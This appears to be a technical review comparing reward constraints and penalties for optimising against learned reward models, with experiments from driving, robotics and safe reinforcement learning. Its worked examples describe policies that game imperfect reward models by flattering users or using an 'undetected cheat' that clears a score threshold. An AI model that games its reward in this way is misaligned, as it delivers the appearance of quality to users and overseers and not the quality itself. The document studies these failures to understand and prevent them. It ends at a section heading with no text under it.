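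A rising score isn't a reliable warning of overoptimization, even when the score is unconstrained. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a robot planner searches for actions that a learned scorer rates highly. On a drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's estimate rose sharply as true return fell. On another task, and with human labels, the estimate fell too, apparently because plans rated highly in advance lost those ratings once the planner revised them. A binding constraint holds the average score fixed, so neither the rise nor the fall would appear in it.

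### Two ways to raise the pressure

The constraint's advantage over a fixed weight depends on how optimization pressure increases. In the table, developers scale up only the task reward. They could instead weaken the KL term, which strengthens both rewards together. The constraint produces the same policies either way because its multiplier adjusts, while a fixed-weight penalty produces different ones.

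Suppose the learned reward has 0.75 times the weight of the task reward, and developers weaken the KL term. Average quality is then −β/4 and average error is 3β/4:

| β | Constraint: Q | S | Penalty of 0.75: Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 8 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

This penalty shows the classic pattern of overoptimization, in which the score rises while quality falls. At β = 8 it still preserves more quality than the constraint, which stops optimizing the score once it reaches 2.

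### More accurate reward models and higher thresholds

If quality has variance σQ² and error has variance σE² under the starting policy, the same steps give

Q = σQ²(θ − βσE²) / (σQ² + σE²).

Average quality falls below the starting policy's level once the optimization pressure β exceeds θ/σE². For a given threshold θ, a larger error variance σE² lowers the pressure at which this happens.

Developers report accuracy more often than variance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) relates the two under the same assumption of normal quality plus independent normal noise. When quality and error have equal variances, the reward model picks the truly better of two random responses 75% of the time. Halving the standard deviation of the error raises this accuracy to about 85%. At θ = 2, it also raises the break-even pressure from 2 to 8 and quality at β = 4 from −1 to 0.8. A modest gain in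 test-set accuracy can therefore make a large difference to quality under pressure, at least as long as the errors stay independent of quality.

Developers could also raise the threshold. If both variances are 1, the formula gives θ = 2 + β as the threshold that keeps average quality at 1.

| β | Threshold needed for Q = 1 | E | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 13 |

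Each additional point of pressure requires raising the threshold by a point, and the whole increase goes into error. The policy also has to move much further. For comparison, the best-of-60,000 sampling that Gao and colleagues tested reaches about 10 nats. At 13 nats, most responses would be unlike anything in an ordinary reward model's training data, so we would have little reason to trust the assumption about the model's errors.

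Constraining each response's score instead of the average hardly changes the outcome. If every response must score at least 2, the average score ends up slightly above 2, and average quality is 1.32, 0.21 and −0.85 at β = 0, 2 and 4. Quality is a little higher than under the average constraint at each β, but it falls slightly faster as β increases. The per-response constraint still treats a score of 2 the same whether it comes from quality or from error.

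### Task rewards that ignore quality or favour the error

Many task rewards are unrelated to quality as people judge it. One might be a reward for putting answers in a format that another program can read. If T is independent of both Q and E, average quality and average error are both θ/2 at every level of pressure. With θ = 2, the constraint and the fixed weight of 1 both give an average quality of 1, and scaling up the task reward does no harm.

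The task reward can also favour the reward model's errors directly. Suppose an assistant earns task reward for keeping users in conversation, and flattery both keeps them there and inflates the reward model's score. In the extreme case T = E, the exponent becomes λ·Q + (λ + β)·E, and the multiplier is (θ − β)/2. Until β reaches θ, average quality and average error are the same as with T = −Q, because the score is fixed and a policy can gain error only by giving up quality.

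At β = θ the multiplier reaches zero and quality is back at 0. The errors that the task reward favours now meet the threshold unaided. Beyond this point a constraint of the form S ≥ θ is slack, which means it has no effect on the policy. The score and the error both keep rising with β, and quality stays at 0. The results at β = 4, with θ = 2, are:

| Task reward | Constraint: Q | S | Fixed weight of 1: Q | S |
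|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes quality (T = −Q) | −1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| Unrelated to both | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Favours the error (T = E) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

In the last row the fixed weight does better because it continues to reward quality after the score passes the threshold, whereas the constraint stops. An upper limit would make matters worse, because holding the score down suppresses quality along with the error. If the average score had to equal 2 exactly, as in one variant that Moskovitz and colleagues trained, the multiplier would turn negative and quality would fall to −1.

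One formula covers these cases. If T = aQ + bE, then while the constraint binds,

Q = (θ + β(a − b)) / 2.

Quality falls as pressure increases whenever the task reward favours error over quality. The constraint preserves more quality than a fixed weight of θ/2 only if a + b is negative, meaning that the task reward lowers the score. If a + b is positive, the multiplier falls and quality ends up lower than it would under the fixed weight.

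The multiplier is therefore an ambiguous warning sign. It rises from 1 to 3 as the error triples when T = −Q, but when T = E it falls from 1 to 0 as the error grows from 1 to 2, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang et al., 2026) proves a related result for ordinary optimization with a learned constraint. In its example, the true limit is u + v ≤ 1, for u and v between 0 and 1. The learned constraint ignores u and only requires v to stay below 1 by some margin. Every objective favours a large v, so the optimizer always picks the largest v that the learned constraint allows. The chosen point satisfies the true limit if the objective favours a small u and violates it if the objective favours a large u. The violation rate therefore equals the share of objectives that favour a large u, and it can be anything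 from 0% to 100% with the same learned constraint.

Thind and colleagues also tested simulations of a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. The optimizer's choices satisfied the learned constraint but broke the true one for 49%, 37% and 51% of objectives, respectively. Adding a safety margin large enough to cover the model's error on about 90% of random inputs barely changed these rates. For the reactor and the plant, they then compared the chosen inputs with random inputs equally close to the learned limit. In almost every run, the margin covered the error less often for the chosen inputs, by 12 to 70 percentage points. Closeness to the limit therefore explains only part of the problem, because the optimizer was also finding inputs near the limit where the model was too lenient.

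With a growing pull toward a known safe point added, the margin came to cover every chosen point in 28 of 30 runs. This is close to a direct test of task pressure, since the learned constraint stayed the same and only the incentive to approach its limit changed. The constraints came from simulator data rather than human judgements, and the optimizer was a solver rather than a reinforcement learning algorithm. But the argument doesn't depend on where the errors come from.

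Errors in a learned constraint can also make a system too cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that had to steer around a forbidden disk and stay inside a workspace. When random noise was added to the exact distances, the planner stopped short of its goal because safe regions were marked as unsafe. It also stopped short when it used a network trained on only half of the workspace, but it reached the goal safely when the network had full training data. One likely reason is that a route has to pass the check along its whole length, so a few false alarms can block it. A language model chooses among a vast number of separate responses, so the constraint can fail if it wrongly passes just one bad response.

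### Why maximizing the score works in this model, and when it fails

The objective formulation trains the model to maximize w·S − KL. In the Gaussian model, average quality and average error then both equal w, so quality keeps rising with the score, as in the earlier example of independent noise.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this more generally. If error is independent of quality, neither has heavy tails (extreme values are very rare), and quality has no upper bound, then average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Because extreme errors are so rare, an extreme score is more likely to come from a mixture of high quality and high error than from error alone.

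In the Gaussian model of Aouad and colleagues, a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K) in true quality, where σ is quality's standard deviation. At 5 nats and σ = 1, the limit is 3.2. Maximizing the score of the 75%-accurate reward model gains 2.2. The constrained policy at β = 4 also moves 5 nats but loses 1, because the task reward determines the direction of the move.

The model therefore favors the objective formulation and can't reproduce the hump-shaped curve that Gao and colleagues measured, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong. Heavy-tailed errors would produce such a curve, but Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They think the likelier cause is that error depends on quality.

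A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that a slight dependence between error and quality is enough for stronger selection to lower quality. Quality is standard normal. For responses with quality between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other responses it is zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, so a calibration check at each level would find no bias. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74. Raising the cutoff to 3 lowers the average to about 0.34, because 97% of the responses that pass have quality between −1 and 1 and a large error. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality tends to 0 as the cutoff rises. The limit is actually 1, since the best responses in that range need the smallest errors to pass. Their point still holds, because stronger selection first lowers average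 quality and never brings it above 1, although much better responses exist.

Rare mistakes can have the same effect without any large errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a policy that almost always gives a good output, with a true reward of 0, and occasionally a bad one, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores good outputs correctly but gives bad ones a positive score γ. If bad outputs start with probability ε, then maximizing the score with a KL weight of 1/β raises their share to

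ε·e^(βγ) / (ε·e^(βγ) + 1 − ε).

For example, with ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs is only 0.004. Bad outputs make up 13% of the total at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of using an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

A modest threshold would help in this case if no task reward opposed it. The starting policy's average score is 0.001, so setting the threshold there would leave the policy unchanged. A threshold of 0.5 would force the policy to produce bad outputs half the time, since only bad outputs earn a positive score. If bad outputs also earned more task reward, no minimum score would discourage them, because they raise the score.

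### A response that passes the threshold

The earlier example had four responses: plain honest, strong honest, a cheat that the reward model detects, and flattery that it overrates. A fifth response, an undetected cheat, has a task reward of 10, a learned reward of 0.7 and a true quality of 0. Without a KL term, adding it changes the choices as follows.

| Formulation | Choice among four | True quality | Choice among five | True quality |
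|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Flattery | 0.3 | Flattery | 0.3 |
| Average constraint, 0.6 | Half caught cheat, half flattery | 0.2 | Undetected cheat | 0 |
| Per-response constraint, 0.6 | Strong honest | 0.6 | Undetected cheat | 0 |

The undetected cheat has the highest task reward and clears the threshold, so both kinds of constraint always select it. The multiplier is zero, and the constraint looks comfortably satisfied. A penalty also fails, selecting the undetected cheat whenever the weight on the learned reward is below 30 and flattery whenever it is above 30.

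The reward model overrates flattery and the undetected cheat by the same amount, 0.7, so the size of the error doesn't explain why one formulation selects flattery and the others select the cheat. Maximizing the score is vulnerable to errors that put a response at the very top, while a constraint is vulnerable to any error that lifts a response over the threshold, provided the task reward favours that response. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes the same weakness in learned safety filters, where unsafe responses can pass the filter and the search for high reward runs over the responses that passed.

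A KL term offers little protection here. With the same KL weight as in the earlier example (1) and equal starting probabilities, adding the fifth response lowers average true quality from 0.35 to 0.02 under the average constraint and from 0.61 to less than 0.01 under the per-response constraint.

Raising the threshold to 0.75 makes the per-response constraint exclude the cheat. Of the responses left, the plain honest one has the highest task reward, and its quality is 0.8. The average constraint at 0.75 still allows a policy that cheats five times out of six and uses flattery the sixth time to raise the average, for an average quality of 0.05. The higher threshold helps the per-response constraint only because the reward model happens to score the honest response above the cheat. If it had given the cheat 0.85, every threshold that excluded the cheat would have excluded both honest responses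 too.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The straight-line formulas depend on the normal distributions, but the direction of the main result does not. Compare the best policies at two levels of pressure, β₁ < β₂, under the same constraint. Let their average task rewards be T₁ and T₂ and their KL divergences K₁ and K₂. Each policy is the best at its own level, so

β₁T₁ − K₁ ≥ β₁T₂ − K₂ and β₂T₂ − K₂ ≥ β₂T₁ − K₁.

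Adding these gives (β₂ − β₁)(T₂ − T₁) ≥ 0, so more pressure never lowers the average task reward. If T = −Q, more pressure never raises average quality, whatever the distributions of quality and error. If the constraint also holds the average score at θ, more pressure never lowers the average error, θ − Q.

Whether Q and E are independent affects how fast quality falls. If they have a correlation of r under the starting policy, with both variances still 1, average quality becomes (θ − β(1 − r))/2. When the reward model tends to overrate bad responses, r is negative and quality falls faster. At θ = 2 and β = 2, for example, a correlation of −0.5 gives a quality of −0.5 instead of 0. A positive correlation slows the decline, but only a correlation of 1 stops it, because the policy could then no longer increase error without also increasing quality. The pure objective's success is more fragile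 because it needs both independence and light tails. The counterexample with unbiased errors shows that it can fail without independence.

All of these calculations also assume that training finds the exact optimum, which real training may not do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies policy gradient training, the standard method for language models, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. It proves that errors on initially improbable responses have almost no effect over a limited training time, because a response's influence on each update is proportional to its probability. Some errors even help, because a policy can get stuck on common, mediocre responses, and scoring these too low can push it toward better ones.

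At the exact optimum, by contrast, a bad output that starts with a probability of one in a thousand can end up with almost all of the probability. The two results are compatible because the starting probability that counts as negligible in Shang and colleagues' proof shrinks exponentially with training time. The policy may never find the undetected bad output in a short run, but find it in a longer run with the same rewards and threshold.

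## Do driving and robot experiments favour constraints over penalties?

Driving and robot experiments favour constraints over fixed penalties when the goal or the surroundings change after developers set the penalty. They are weaker evidence about whether constraints limit exploitation, because in most of them the constraint is accurate for the final policy's behaviour.

### One penalty weight, three roads

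*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies problems where the goal is easy to state but the limits depend on human judgement. Its main example is a car that should hold a target speed while driving in a way people find safe and comfortable. The developers know the task reward but have to learn the constraint from feedback on individual drives.

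The simulated road has three lanes. A controller is a fixed sequence of 20 steering and acceleration commands. Its cost is a weighted sum of features of the drive. Getting too close to another car has a weight of 0.8, driving backwards 0.5, and speeding or leaving the street 0.3 each. Lane position and alignment with the street have much smaller weights. A drive is acceptable if its cost is at most 1.

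Lindner and colleagues compared a penalty with a constraint in a base scenario and two variations:

| Scenario | Task reward | Penalty kept from the base scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Hold the target speed | Drives acceptably | Drives acceptably |
| Changed goal | Pull over to the right | Fails to pull over | Pulls over safely |
| Blocked road | Hold the target speed, with three vehicles in the way | Heads through the vehicles | Stops before them |

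The penalty is too strong for the changed goal and too weak for the blocked road. A made-up example shows why no single weight may suit both. Suppose the cost is limited to 1, and pulling over adds 0.9 to the task reward and 0.6 to the cost, which keeps the drive within the limit. With a penalty instead of a limit, the car pulls over only if the penalty weight is below 1.5. If forcing a way through the blocked road adds 3 to the task reward and 1.5 to the cost, only a weight above 2 prevents it. The limit gives the right behaviour in both cases, because it allows the car to pull over and prevents it from forcing its way through.

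Lindner and colleagues tried a range of penalty weights, and each scenario needed a different one. Even the smallest weight that kept the cost within the limit gave less task reward than the constraint did. This is probably because the car has to use a single controller rather than a mix of two, so there may be no fixed weight that selects the best acceptable controller, as in the cos/sin problem. Gaps between the weights they tried may also explain part of the difference.

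The penalties and constraints in this comparison both used the true cost formula, so it tests how well they transfer when the preference signal has no errors. The result extends the tuning argument of Ramirez and colleagues to changing goals, but the comparison doesn't test overoptimization.

### What it costs to learn the limit

In a separate experiment, the algorithm had to learn the cost from yes-or-no feedback. The simulator, rather than a person, generated each answer at random, with a probability that depended on the true cost.

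The algorithm starts with a set of precomputed controllers and keeps a range of plausible constraint values for each. It accepts a controller once the whole range is within the limit and rejects it once the whole range is above the limit. It also drops any controller with a lower task reward than the best accepted one. Further questions cover only the remaining controllers. When none are left, the algorithm recommends the accepted controller with the highest task reward.

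With ranges wide enough to guarantee a correct answer with 95% probability, this took about 100,000 answers. Narrower, hand-tuned ranges took only about 1,000. They lack the guarantee, but they still found the right controller in every test as long as they were above a certain width. In the worst case, the number of answers grows as d/C², where d is the number of features and C is the smallest gap between any controller's cost and the limit, so halving that gap quadruples the number of answers.

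This procedure leaves few errors for optimization of the task reward to exploit. It may try unacceptable drives while learning, since they happen in simulation, but it makes its final choice only after resolving every uncertainty that could change it. Most of the questions concern controllers that have a high task reward but might break the limit, and optimizing the task reward would favour these controllers. The method also assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, so enough answers will remove any error. Developers of language models can't list every possible response, and more preference data may not correct a reward model's mistakes.

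### Constraints learned from demonstrations

Developers can also infer constraints from the behaviour of someone who follows them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) starts with a known task reward and expert demonstrations. If a policy can get more reward than the expert by doing something the expert never does, the method treats that behaviour as probably forbidden. A neural network gives every state and action a permission score between 0 and 1. Training alternates between finding a good policy under the current scores and lowering the scores of whatever that policy does and the expert doesn't. An extra term in the training objective favours forbidding as little as possible.

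They trained the network on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind its starting point. They then used the learned constraint on an Ant with two disabled legs and on a simple point-shaped robot that earned reward for moving in a circle. Both robots matched expert performance. Two simpler ways of learning the constraint led to zero violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less than robots trained with no constraint. So a low violation count doesn't show that a learned constraint is accurate.

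The transfer was fairly easy because the constraint concerned only the robot's position. For the point robot, Anwar and colleagues trained the network on position alone, since Ant's other measurements were specific to its body. Other constraints depend on how a robot moves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that this kind of learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, as well as the failures themselves. For example, a truck needs more distance than a small car to avoid a crash, so a constraint learned from the car would let the truck get too close.

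Anwar and colleagues also tested a flawed task reward. An agent on a small track earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile, though its designers wanted it to drive laps. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on one tile and outscored the expert. With the learned constraint, it performed as well as the expert. This experiment is closer to a test of exploitation, but the constraint kept changing in response to the policy's behaviour, whereas developers often train a reward model once and freeze it.

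### Penalties learned from demonstrations

A penalty can also be learned from the same demonstrations. However, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a single penalty may not reproduce the right constrained behaviour for two different task rewards, even if it can take any value in each state. Their method instead learns a constraint that treats any mixture of the demonstrated behaviours as safe and everything else as unsafe. If the demonstrations are safe and the measurements exact, this constraint may exclude some safe policies but never permits an unsafe one, however strongly the policy is optimized for the task reward.

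One study compared the two approaches at a simulated road junction. Both learned from demonstrations of left and right turns, and the car was then rewarded for going straight. The penalties led to many more violations on this new task than on the original ones, probably because they were no longer the right size. Cars trained with penalties usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and came too close to other vehicles. The constraint method stayed safe, although it sometimes found no acceptable policy and left the car standing still before the junction. It needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well.

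*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a learned penalty fails when the rewards change. An unsafe path earns 2 and a safe path earns 1, but the expert takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe path explains this choice, because it reduces that path's total to 0.5. If the rewards change to 2.5 and 0.5, the unsafe path earns 1 after the penalty and the safe path earns 0.5, so the agent takes the unsafe path. A ban on the unsafe state would still keep the agent on the safe path.

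In one of their gridworld tests, Yue and colleagues varied only the reward for reaching the goal, which measures the effect of task pressure fairly directly. They learned a penalty and a constraint with this reward at 1, then increased it in steps to 2. The penalty became unsafe at 1.6, while the constraint remained safe throughout. On a simulated running robot with 10% higher rewards and noisier observations, the learned penalty again failed to prevent violations, and the constraint transferred better.

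A learned constraint can also fail when the environment changes. In another of their examples, a forbidden square has a true cost of 1, and the limit is 0.8, ignoring discounting. A learned cost of 0.85 is too low but still rules out the square, so the error has no visible effect in the original environment. If the environment changes so that the agent enters the square only 90% of the time, the expected learned cost of that route falls to 0.765, which is within the limit. The agent then takes the route, even though its expected true cost is 0.9 and it should still be forbidden.

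Penalties do have an advantage when conditions stay the same. In Yue and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the number of samples needed is about 1/(1 − γ)² times as high for a constraint as for a penalty, where γ is the discount factor. That is about 11 times at γ = 0.7, the value they used in the gridworlds. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) likewise found that a simpler method, which treats the constraint as a correction to the reward, performed at least as well as earlier constraint-learning methods on standard control tasks.

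### Constraints that sensors can check

Engineers can write some constraints directly in physical units. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking controllers for seven legged robots weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms, using 11 constraints and only three reward terms. The only reward weight they had to change between robots was the one on motor torque, which varied thirtyfold. They also adjusted some limits, such as how high the feet should lift. Because constraints handled joint limits and walking style, they avoided similar tuning for many other terms. When they tuned a 12-term reward without constraints for one robot and used it on a heavier one, the walking style transferred less well.

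Doubling the weight on torque or on smoothness left every constraint satisfied. This is mild evidence that constraints hold when the objective changes. But these constraints used quantities such as joint angles and foot contacts rather than a learned reward, so the robot couldn't satisfy them by exploiting a reward model's errors.

Developers can also get some of the benefits of a constraint by adjusting the weights during training. The method in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reduces the weight on the task reward relative to the penalties as a robot approaches a limit. On a 60-kilogram quadruped, it led to almost no violations during training and up to 50% more task reward than comparable methods.

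### Maximizing the learned reward and constraining the task

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, reverse the usual roles. Their method, ConsMimic, maximizes a style reward that comes from demonstrations, while the task reward only has to stay near its best level. For walking robots, the style reward comes from a discriminator, a network trained to tell the robot's movements from the demonstrated ones. If V is a policy's expected task reward, V* is the best level so far and U is its expected style reward, the problem is

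maximize U subject to V ≥ α·V*,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Training begins with the task reward alone, which gives a first estimate of V*. After that, the method regularly updates the estimate:

V* ← max(V*, V).

If the robot gets better at the task while learning the style, the requirement rises too. The multiplier λ balances the two rewards by giving the task a weight of σ(λ) and the style a weight of 1 − σ(λ), where σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model. Keeping both weights between 0 and 1 makes training more stable, but it also means the method no longer solves the constrained problem exactly.

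Wen and colleagues compared ConsMimic with training on the task alone and with fixed style weights of 0.2 and 0.5. The six tasks used a robot arm, a quadruped and a humanoid, and the demonstrations never quite matched the task. For example, the humanoid had to climb stairs after demonstrations on flat ground. A style weight of 0.5 gave the closest imitation, but the humanoid trained with it failed on stairs and stepping stones. ConsMimic's task reward stayed close to that of task-only training, and it imitated the demonstrations better than every other method that could do the tasks. The comparison included only two fixed weights, so a more careful search for the best weight might have narrowed the gap.

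The parameter α worked as intended on the robot arm. At α = 1.0 the arm did not follow the demonstrated style, at 0.9 it adopted some of it, and at 0.8 it followed the demonstration closely while still meeting the task requirement.

On a real quadruped, average mechanical energy was 14.5% lower than with the task-only controller (1,143 joules versus 1,337), but the saving is uncertain because the reported spreads were 450 and 515 joules. The change in gait is clearer, as the average time each foot spent in the air rose from 0.28 to 0.37 seconds, with spreads of 0.02 and 0.04.

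The task constraint did not prevent problems with the learned reward. When the demonstrations fitted the task poorly, the policy sometimes repeated only part of the walking cycle. Wen and colleagues fixed this by changing the style reward so that it also scored mirror images of each movement. On stepping stones, this raised a measure of symmetry from 0.64 to 0.72.

### Which signal should be the constraint?

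The driving study constrained the signal that only had to be good enough, even though developers had to learn it. ConsMimic constrained the signal that its developers trusted more. A good constraint needs both a level beyond which improvement matters little and accuracy around that level for the outputs that the other reward favours. A robot's walking speed meets both conditions. A learned score for code quality may meet only the first, as with policy D in the coding example.

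With a KL term, using the learned reward as the constraint and the task reward as the objective, or the reverse, amounts to optimizing a weighted sum of the two, so swapping their roles doesn't by itself make new policies available. As optimization gets stronger, whichever reward is the constraint stays at a fixed level while the other keeps rising.

In the earlier Gaussian model with T = −Q, when the learned reward was constrained, each extra point of task pressure lowered average quality by half a point. If the average task reward instead has to reach a fixed level τ, average quality stays at −τ while that constraint binds, and optimizing the learned reward more strongly only adds error. But this model can't reproduce the ordinary overoptimization that maximizing a learned reward can cause.

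In the five-response example, the result depends heavily on how much task reward developers require. If every response must earn a task reward of at least 2, the plain honest response has the highest learned reward of the qualifying responses, and its true quality is 0.8. If the minimum is 4, the undetected cheat has a higher learned reward than the strong honest response (0.7 against 0.6), and true quality falls to 0. Requiring an average of 2 also works badly, because the policy with the highest average learned reward then flatters eight times out of nine and uses the undetected cheat the ninth time, for an average true quality of 0.27.

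ConsMimic's way of setting the requirement would be risky here. Training first on the task reward alone would find the undetected cheat, which earns 10. With α = 0.8, every later policy would have to average at least 8, which it could do only by cheating most of the time. Since V* never falls, the requirement would stay that high.

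## Do safe reinforcement learning agents exploit errors in the cost signal?

Safe reinforcement learning uses constraints to limit costs such as collisions. In the standard benchmarks, the simulator supplies the cost, so the cost contains no errors to exploit. But agents also rely on a learned estimate of future cost, and training favours behaviour that exploits errors in that estimate. In two experiments from 2026, researchers built an exploit into the environment. Penalizing or constraining the exploit reduced it in both, but the researchers had written the cost to target that exploit.

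### Benchmarks with a correct cost

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave the field a common set of tests. Simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards, and the layout changes every episode. At each step the simulator returns the task reward and, separately, a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) compares two ways of keeping the average cost per episode below a limit. Lagrangian methods weight the cost by a multiplier, which they adjust throughout training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead calculates this weight from scratch at every update. It looks for the best policy within a small distance of the current one, using approximations of how the reward and cost will change. In principle, this keeps every intermediate policy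 close to the limit, as well as the final one.

The table shows averages over 18 environments, with three training runs in each. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A score of 1 equals the result of PPO without a constraint.

| Method | Task reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
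| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed at least 97% of the excess cost but earned only a quarter to a third of the task reward that unconstrained agents earned. CPO kept most of the reward but removed less than half of the excess cost, which surprised Ray and colleagues. One likely reason is that small errors in CPO's approximations add up over many updates.

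Newer tests show a smaller gap. On four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, *CSPO* (2026) reports average costs of 25.0 to 33.3 for CPO and 22.0 to 26.8 for PPO with a multiplier.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The methods included a fixed penalty, which subtracts the cost from the reward, but not CPO. The table shows the share of tasks on which the final policy stayed within the limit.

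| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed penalty did as well as the multiplier on the easiest level but much worse on the others. This fits the driving results, where a weight that suited one road was wrong for another. The multiplier again reduced task reward a lot. It gave the highest reward of any safe policy in only 2 of the 24 environments, compared with 8 for P3O, a method that increases a penalty whenever the policy breaks the limit. The approach from *Saute RL*, which had almost eliminated costs in its own tests, stayed within the limit in only a quarter of the environments.

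Other researchers have had less success with multipliers. In the *SteinGate* (2026) tests, PPO and TRPO with a multiplier stayed above the cost limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) found that PPO with a multiplier often ended up with low reward, poor safety or both. Both papers introduce competing methods, so their multiplier baselines may be less carefully tuned. But the disagreement suggests that a multiplier's success depends heavily on the task and the settings.

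Unlike exploitation of a reward model, these failures appear in the measured score, because the simulator counts every collision.

Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the alignment problem (getting an agent to do what its users intend) from the reward to the cost. They reply that developers can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. The driving experiments support the conjecture about reuse. Safety Gym's costs are correct, so it can't test whether agents exploit errors in a learned cost.

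### Errors in the estimate of future cost

The simulator gives the exact cost of each step, but an agent also needs an estimate of the cost an action will lead to later. A neural network called a cost critic learns to predict that later cost from experience. Its estimate for taking action a in state s is Q(s, a).

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain why these estimates tend to be too low. Suppose an agent is over its cost limit and trying to reduce its cost. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the critic moves its estimate for the current action towards

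c + γ · (the lowest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′),

where c is the cost of this step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the lowest one is likely to be an action whose cost the critic has underestimated. In symbols, if ε is noise with an average of zero,

E[ min (Q + ε) ] ≤ min Q.

For example, suppose five actions all lead to a future cost of 20, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The lowest of the five estimates is then about 15.3 on average. If the limit is 18, the state will usually look safe even though every action exceeds it. The critic also uses this low estimate to update its estimates for earlier states, so the error spreads to them.

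Most methods in these benchmarks train a separate policy network instead of picking the exact minimum, but training still shifts the policy towards actions with low estimated costs. This is a form of overoptimization in which the critic is the learned model. The same effect appeared in the Gaussian model, where a higher multiplier raised the average error as well as quality.

Gao, Ding and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the critic's estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low for both CPO and a PID-controlled multiplier.

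Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found the same bias in robot navigation tasks where costs are rare. Critics underestimated the cost early in training, and agents exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests. They consider this bias the main bottleneck on such tasks. The methods they study also use the critic's estimate to update the multiplier, so underestimation makes unsafe actions look safe and lowers the weight on the cost.

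In a separate driving simulation, an agent trained with their own method, which uses more cautious cost estimates, collided in 12 of 2,000 test runs at a junction without traffic lights. An agent trained with a PID-controlled multiplier collided in 183. Cautious estimates may explain only part of the difference, because their method also learns more from the same amount of data, and they trained each method only once.

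Gao, Ding and colleagues' correction, called MICE, keeps a memory of states where the agent recently incurred a cost. It adds an extra cost m to states that resemble the ones in memory, so the critic's target becomes

c + β·m + γ · (the average Q(s′, a′) under the policy).

The weight β rises when the critic underestimates the costs the agent later incurs, and falls when the critic overestimates them. It also shrinks over time, so that the extra cost disappears as the critic becomes accurate.

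The MICE paper tests its method on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. On four running tasks with a speed limit, it reports that MICE never broke the limit during training. On four navigation tasks, MICE broke the limit much less than earlier methods did, with similar or higher task reward. The critic's bias also moved close to zero. The size of the improvement is hard to state because the paper plots costs over training but doesn't give violation rates with and without the correction.

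General caution did not explain the benefit. When a constant replaced the memory-based cost, task reward fell, and agents broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with a constant of 3. Using the higher of two critics' estimates, a pessimistic approach, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

MICE works because the simulator keeps supplying correct costs. The simulator identifies the unsafe states to store in memory, and MICE uses the observed costs to tell whether β is too low. Gao, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that costs outside a simulator may be noisy. With a reward model in place of the simulator, the same method would make the critic better at predicting the reward model's scores. If the reward model wrongly scored a bad answer as acceptable, even a perfect critic would reproduce that error.

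### An exploit in a cleaning task

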